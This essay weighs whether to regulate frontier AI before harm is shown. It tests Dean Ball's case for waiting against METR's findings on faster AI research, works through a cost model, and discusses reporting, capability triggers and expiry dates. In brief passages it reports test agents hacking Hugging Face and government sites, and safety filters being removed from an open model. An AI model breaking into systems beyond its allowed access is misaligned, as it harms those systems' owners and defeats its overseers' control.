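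The argument from rivalry is stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident takes little time away from building models. Security rules may even help in a race, because they make models harder to steal. In early December EconoTimes relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments, which gives a government worried about rivals a reason to require better security soon. Rivalry also doesn't prevent all restraint. EconoTimes reported the same day that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027. Apple's prompt showed how much one company can change by itself, but Anthropic has less reach because it controls only its own models, while Apple controlled every iPhone.

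## Whether to regulate frontier AI before harm is shown

A strict AI safety rule adopted today would certainly impose costs, but the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never come. Waiting avoids those costs if the danger does not exist, but if the danger is real, governments may act too late. In 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, Dean Ball made a careful argument for waiting. Events since then have tested each of its premises.

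### Ball's three premises

In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball accepted that AI models might become dangerous and said he would not be shocked if evidence of it came soon. He wanted legislators to wait for that evidence. It would let them write a more precise law and would probably prompt action by the federal government, which he thought was better suited to the task than California. He also did not want to set a precedent for regulating new technologies based on speculation.

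Supporters of SB 1047 replied that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late. Ball answered that this reply requires three beliefs at once:

1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will control those models. Developers might release the most advanced ones openly from the start, or keep them private but control them badly. Open developers might copy dangerous abilities and release them, or a malicious group might build its own model.
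3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

He found the first belief the most plausible, because the damage from a cyberattack depends on the value of the target as well as the skill of the attacker. He thought the other two very unlikely.

A legislator can want a rule without holding any of these beliefs, as long as they think the combination is likely enough to guard against. If each of the three had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. But they are not independent, since a sudden leap would leave governments less time to respond.

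### A sudden leap

Progress has sped up at least once since Ball wrote. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of the study's four measures showed no acceleration.

The most discussed evidence is a newer report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating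 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

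Ball's doubt that AI would leap from harmless to catastrophic without warning has held up so far, even with faster progress. The closest thing to such a leap was Mythos's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic discovered before any general release. Faster progress does more to weaken his third premise. If models improve twice as fast, a change he expected to take 6 to 18 months takes 3 to 9, and legislatures have not sped up to match.

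### Control by the developers

Ball expected companies to keep control of their private models because customers use them through the companies' servers, which lets the companies watch for abuse and cut off abusers.

In 2026, AI systems caused harm while companies were still developing them. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) also describes attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Because the companies had not yet released the models involved, monitoring customers could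 not have prevented the attacks.

These break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they are the clearest evidence against Ball's argument. He says that only one of the four ways of losing control has to occur, and he had judged this one improbable because the companies seemed careful.

### The speed of governments

Ball thought governments would react quickly once they felt threatened. During the pandemic, they had taken control of much of daily life within weeks. He also pointed out that the US government could seize an AI company's computers under the Defense Production Act.

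The White House reacted quickly to Mythos. President Trump signed the order on testing frontier models on 1 June 2026. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules the next day, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft appeared the same week (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The order was a weaker version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn, and it ruled out compulsory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. Ball thought it created a licensing system anyway. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT 5.6 to a small set of US companies. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

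Ball was therefore right that the government would not be indifferent. But his main reason for waiting was that evidence would produce a more precise rule, and he described the first response as extremely vague. Congress has still not passed a safety law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in mid-November California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and Trahan published a new federal bill. These are only proposals, but they show that legislators are responding to evidence of faster progress.

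### Ball's later views

Reasoning models changed Ball's mind about some rules. By September 2025, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he supported SB 53, the disclosure law that followed SB 1047. He still opposed anything ambitious, because "regulation invites path dependency". For example, a law written to prevent rogue AI might hold back openly released models, which could turn out to be the best protection against a few companies becoming too powerful.

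*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, describes an "intelligence explosion" as a live possibility. Once AI does most AI research, it argues, systems much more intelligent than people could follow within a few months to a couple of years. It acknowledges that the public was mostly relying on faith in the companies. Even so, it opposes compulsory safety standards, arguing that officials are unlikely to write good ones. It proposes that private experts check whether companies follow their own safety plans, as auditors check company accounts.

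According to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, so he now works for a company that strict rules would bind. At Harvard in October he predicted that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis". A law written in a crisis is unlikely to be the well-informed, precise one he hoped waiting would bring.

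### The case for acting early

The case for acting early does not depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers often don't know what their models can do. After GPT-3 became widely available, researchers took nine months to discover that it reasoned better when asked to think step by step. A dangerous ability could similarly go unnoticed until after release. Safeguards may not contain it, because users find ways around them. Researchers removed the safety filters from one openly released Meta model for less than $200.

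Once copies of a dangerous frontier AI model are in circulation, regulators cannot recall them. An effective rule therefore has to apply before the model is released, when no one has yet seen it cause harm.

Governments also need years to prepare, because they have to hire experts, set up secure testing and pass flexible laws, as Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*.

The political argument for regulating early is that the industry may become too strong to regulate later. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that policymakers learn how to regulate a technology mainly by watching people use it, but that wider use also makes its industry more powerful. That power comes from money, a large workforce, public sympathy and jobs in the right electoral districts. By the time policymakers know which rule is best, they may be unable to pass it. Callander's example is the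 cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

The argument is plausible, but Callander does not measure how often industries win the race. The advertising industry helped keep a consent requirement out of the EU's first cookie rule, but it was much richer when it lost on the same point in 2009 and again with the GDPR.

AI companies are also divided: Anthropic supported SB 53, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Callander thinks such divisions help, because rivals that lobby against each other reveal what they know. To keep the industry from gaining too much power, he suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI early, or separating the parts of the industry with the most money from those with the most jobs. He acknowledges the industry might capture the agency.

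His theory also implies a risk in regulating early. The first companies in a market can lobby for standards that suit their own technology and shut out better alternatives. Industry power can therefore entrench bad rules adopted early, in addition to blocking good ones later.

### A simple model of when to act

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would cause harm H. A rule costs K and prevents the harm completely. If the government waits, it learns whether the danger is real before any harm occurs, but there is a probability q that by then it can no longer pass an effective rule.

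Acting now costs K whatever the truth is. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, waiting costs H with probability q and K otherwise, so the expected cost of waiting is p × (qH + (1 − q)K). Acting now is better when K is less than that, which works out as:

q > K(1 − p) / (p(H − K))

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster (p = 0.1) that would do twenty times as much harm as the rule (H = 100, K = 5). If q is the chance that waiting will make the rule impossible, the expected loss is 5 from acting now and 0.5 + 9.5q from waiting. Waiting is therefore better unless q is above about 0.47, which is close to an even chance.

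Early rules may also be faulty. If there is a 20% chance that the early rule has a lasting fault that costs another 10, acting now costs 7 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.68. The table shows how other changes to the original figures affect the threshold.

| Change to the original figures | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| A faulty early rule persists with probability 0.2 and costs 10 | 0.68 |
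| The danger is twice as likely (p = 0.2) | 0.21 |
| The rule costs 2 instead of 5 | 0.18 |
| The rule prevents only half the harm | 1.00, so never |
| A real danger has a 30% chance of striking during the wait | 0.25 |
| Legislators repeal the rule if the danger is not real, so it then costs only 1 | 0.09 |

Ball doubts that officials could write good standards, which corresponds to the row in which the rule prevents only half the harm. If he is right, early standards are not worth their cost at these figures, however hard it would be to act later. He also argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that AI companies have only a few months to profit from a new model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay in releasing it is expensive. This makes K large for a rule that holds back releases and small for one that only requires reports.

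The final row has the lowest threshold because a government that can easily repeal a mistaken rule can justify acting on much weaker evidence. Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable, and this applies his advice to the law itself.

### Why advertising supplies no value for q

The US Congress has passed no general privacy law in the 26 years since the FTC asked for one, which is the best evidence from advertising that rules are hard to pass once an industry is established. The GDPR and California's binding opt-out signal are evidence to the contrary, because both came late and against an established industry. The EU governments' removal of Article 88b from their draft falls between the two, since a repair was available and they declined it.

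In other episodes, some faulty early rules persisted and others did not. The "actual knowledge" test in the US children's privacy law persisted, while the 1997 cookie standard lapsed. Winter and Bullock add a 1992 US home-taping law that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. The EU cookie rule came late, so it isn't evidence of whether early rules persist.

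This history does not establish a value of q for AI. Congress and California faced the same industry in the same years with opposite results, so q depends heavily on which legislature has to act. In addition, q in the model is the chance of failure after the danger has become clear to everyone, and advertising never reached that point, since people still disagree about how much harm tracking does. Proof of a deadly AI danger might push a law through in weeks, or it might come when AI companies are far richer than the advertising networks ever were, which could make a law harder to pass.

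The two risks also tend to rise together. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law. A legislature that slow would struggle both to pass a good rule later and to repair a bad one passed now. People who cite a deadlocked Congress as a reason to act early or to wait usually mention only one of these effects.

### Published models of regulatory timing

Economists have built fuller models, which differ mainly in how society learns about the danger, and Callander compares three of them. In the first, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), society chooses how fast to adopt a risky new technology while it learns about the risk. If it can learn in the laboratory, without the industry growing, it should hold the technology back until it knows more. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity,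 faster technical progress means society should adopt the technology more slowly. If AI meets those conditions, METR's estimate is a reason to slow its adoption.

In this model, the cautious choice is to delay the technology, whereas Ball wants to delay the rule and let companies continue.

Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about harms by using the technology. If so, slower adoption also delays evidence about them, and it can be best to let the industry grow despite the risk, or even to speed up its growth.

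Companies can learn about some of AI's dangers without releasing a model. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing. The effects of AI on jobs or elections, however, will become clear only with wide use. This difference favours strict rules for dangers that tests can reveal and more patience with the rest.

In a model by Callander and Li (2024), companies know more about the harms than policymakers do. Policymakers have trouble getting this information from the companies, and stronger competition makes it harder. Anthropic's redactions are consistent with this, since the company told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

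The other three models are about whether policymakers can learn in time. In his own argument, Callander adds political power, asking whether policymakers can still act on what they have learned.

### Building expertise and reporting first

Winter and Bullock try to avoid the choice between acting and waiting. They agree with Ball that governments are bad at predicting technology and that early rules tend to stay in place. But they want governments to spend almost without limit now on the ability to regulate later. Their plan includes confidential reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, public testing bodies, better security against theft and much higher pay for government AI experts. It would place very little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which the government later abandoned, would have required about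 five companies to each send one email every few months.

In the model, the plan lowers q for a very small K. Some critics worry that officials with more power will regulate too much, and Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise them. They leave wider emergency powers out of the plan because of the risk of abuse, and cite the US Department of War's attempts to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. Other critics prefer private oversight, but Winter and Bullock reply that even the leading private schemes need a competent government office to license the overseers.

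The main objection is that information does not make anyone act. Congress had the FTC's surveys of online privacy in 2000 and still passed no general privacy law.

Incident reporting also depends on companies filing the reports. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the unclear scope of the reporting duty may be partly to blame, a problem legislators could fix.

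### Duties triggered by measured capabilities

Winter and Bullock also suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require a company to admit outside inspectors once AI doubles the speed of its research. Such a rule imposes almost no burden if the danger never appears, and legislators could pass it before the industry has a strong reason to fight it.

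Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold of this kind. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe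 from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

A legal duty set at a factor of two would have run into the same difficulty. Because METR's range was 1.1 to 2.9, lawyers for either side could have found an analysis to support their case. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is not getting easier. Definitions are also a problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether AI is improving itself when a coding agent tidies up the software used for training, or only when the agent runs experiments and picks the best results.

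The most serious objection to applying a law only after a company discovers a dangerous ability is that the company then has a reason not to look for one, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues. The US children's privacy law similarly gave websites a reason not to learn their users' ages, since knowing could bring them under the law. Legislators could require all large developers to test their models, but then at least one duty would have to apply before any dangerous ability was found.

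Companies' own measurements are a weak basis for a legal duty. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and imprecise staff survey. An outside evaluator with a legal right to see the data would be a better judge than the company.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI laws should apply to companies above a certain size, whatever models they build. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They leave open how strict the duties should be.

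One argument for replacing compute thresholds is that computation is hard to count. It is unclear, for example, whether repeated work should count twice when a developer restarts a failed training run, or whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data. Other fixed figures can become outdated too. Winter and Bullock note that SB 1047's cost test of $100 million would have been out of date within months, because DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final run for the base model behind its best system.

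Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a research method, or dozens of small models might do together what none could do alone. Rules that apply to companies rather than individual models can cover these cases. They should also need fewer updates, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their training methods. California and New York partly take this approach by using revenue tests.

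A company that spends $1.2 billion a year could try to stay under a spending threshold by moving half of its research into a second firm, so that each spends $600 million. Courts and bank regulators can already treat firms under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

Small developers are a harder problem. If cheap models become able to help people build biological weapons, a law for billion-dollar companies will miss many of the developers that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, which is true, but those rules would not cover the smaller ones.

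### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Some well-known American examples suggest that, in practice, these clauses often don't address the worry about faulty early rules as directly as they seem to.

In 1998, the year it passed the children's privacy law, Congress also barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on Internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The Patriot Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance powers to expire in 2005. Congress reviewed them and added some safeguards, but made fourteen permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, when Congress could not agree on a renewal. A ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended because Congress did not renew it.

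These cases are too few and too famous to show how often sunset clauses lead to a real review. The expiry dates forced Congress to decide by a deadline, but they did not ensure that it based its decisions on evidence of how well the laws had worked.

The main objection to a sunset clause is that it helps the law's opponents, who only have to prevent a renewal vote. If Callander is right, AI companies will be stronger on the renewal date than when the law passed. A sunset clause on a safety rule would then reduce the risk of a lasting mistake but increase the risk of having no rule in force when the danger appears.

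The default outcome if legislators do nothing is therefore very important. When a safety rule expires, companies no longer have to follow it, whereas the expiry of the House draft's pre-emption would free the states to regulate. Legislators could also write a safety rule that continues by default but requires a public review and a vote on a fixed date, so that the protection would remain if the legislature deadlocked.
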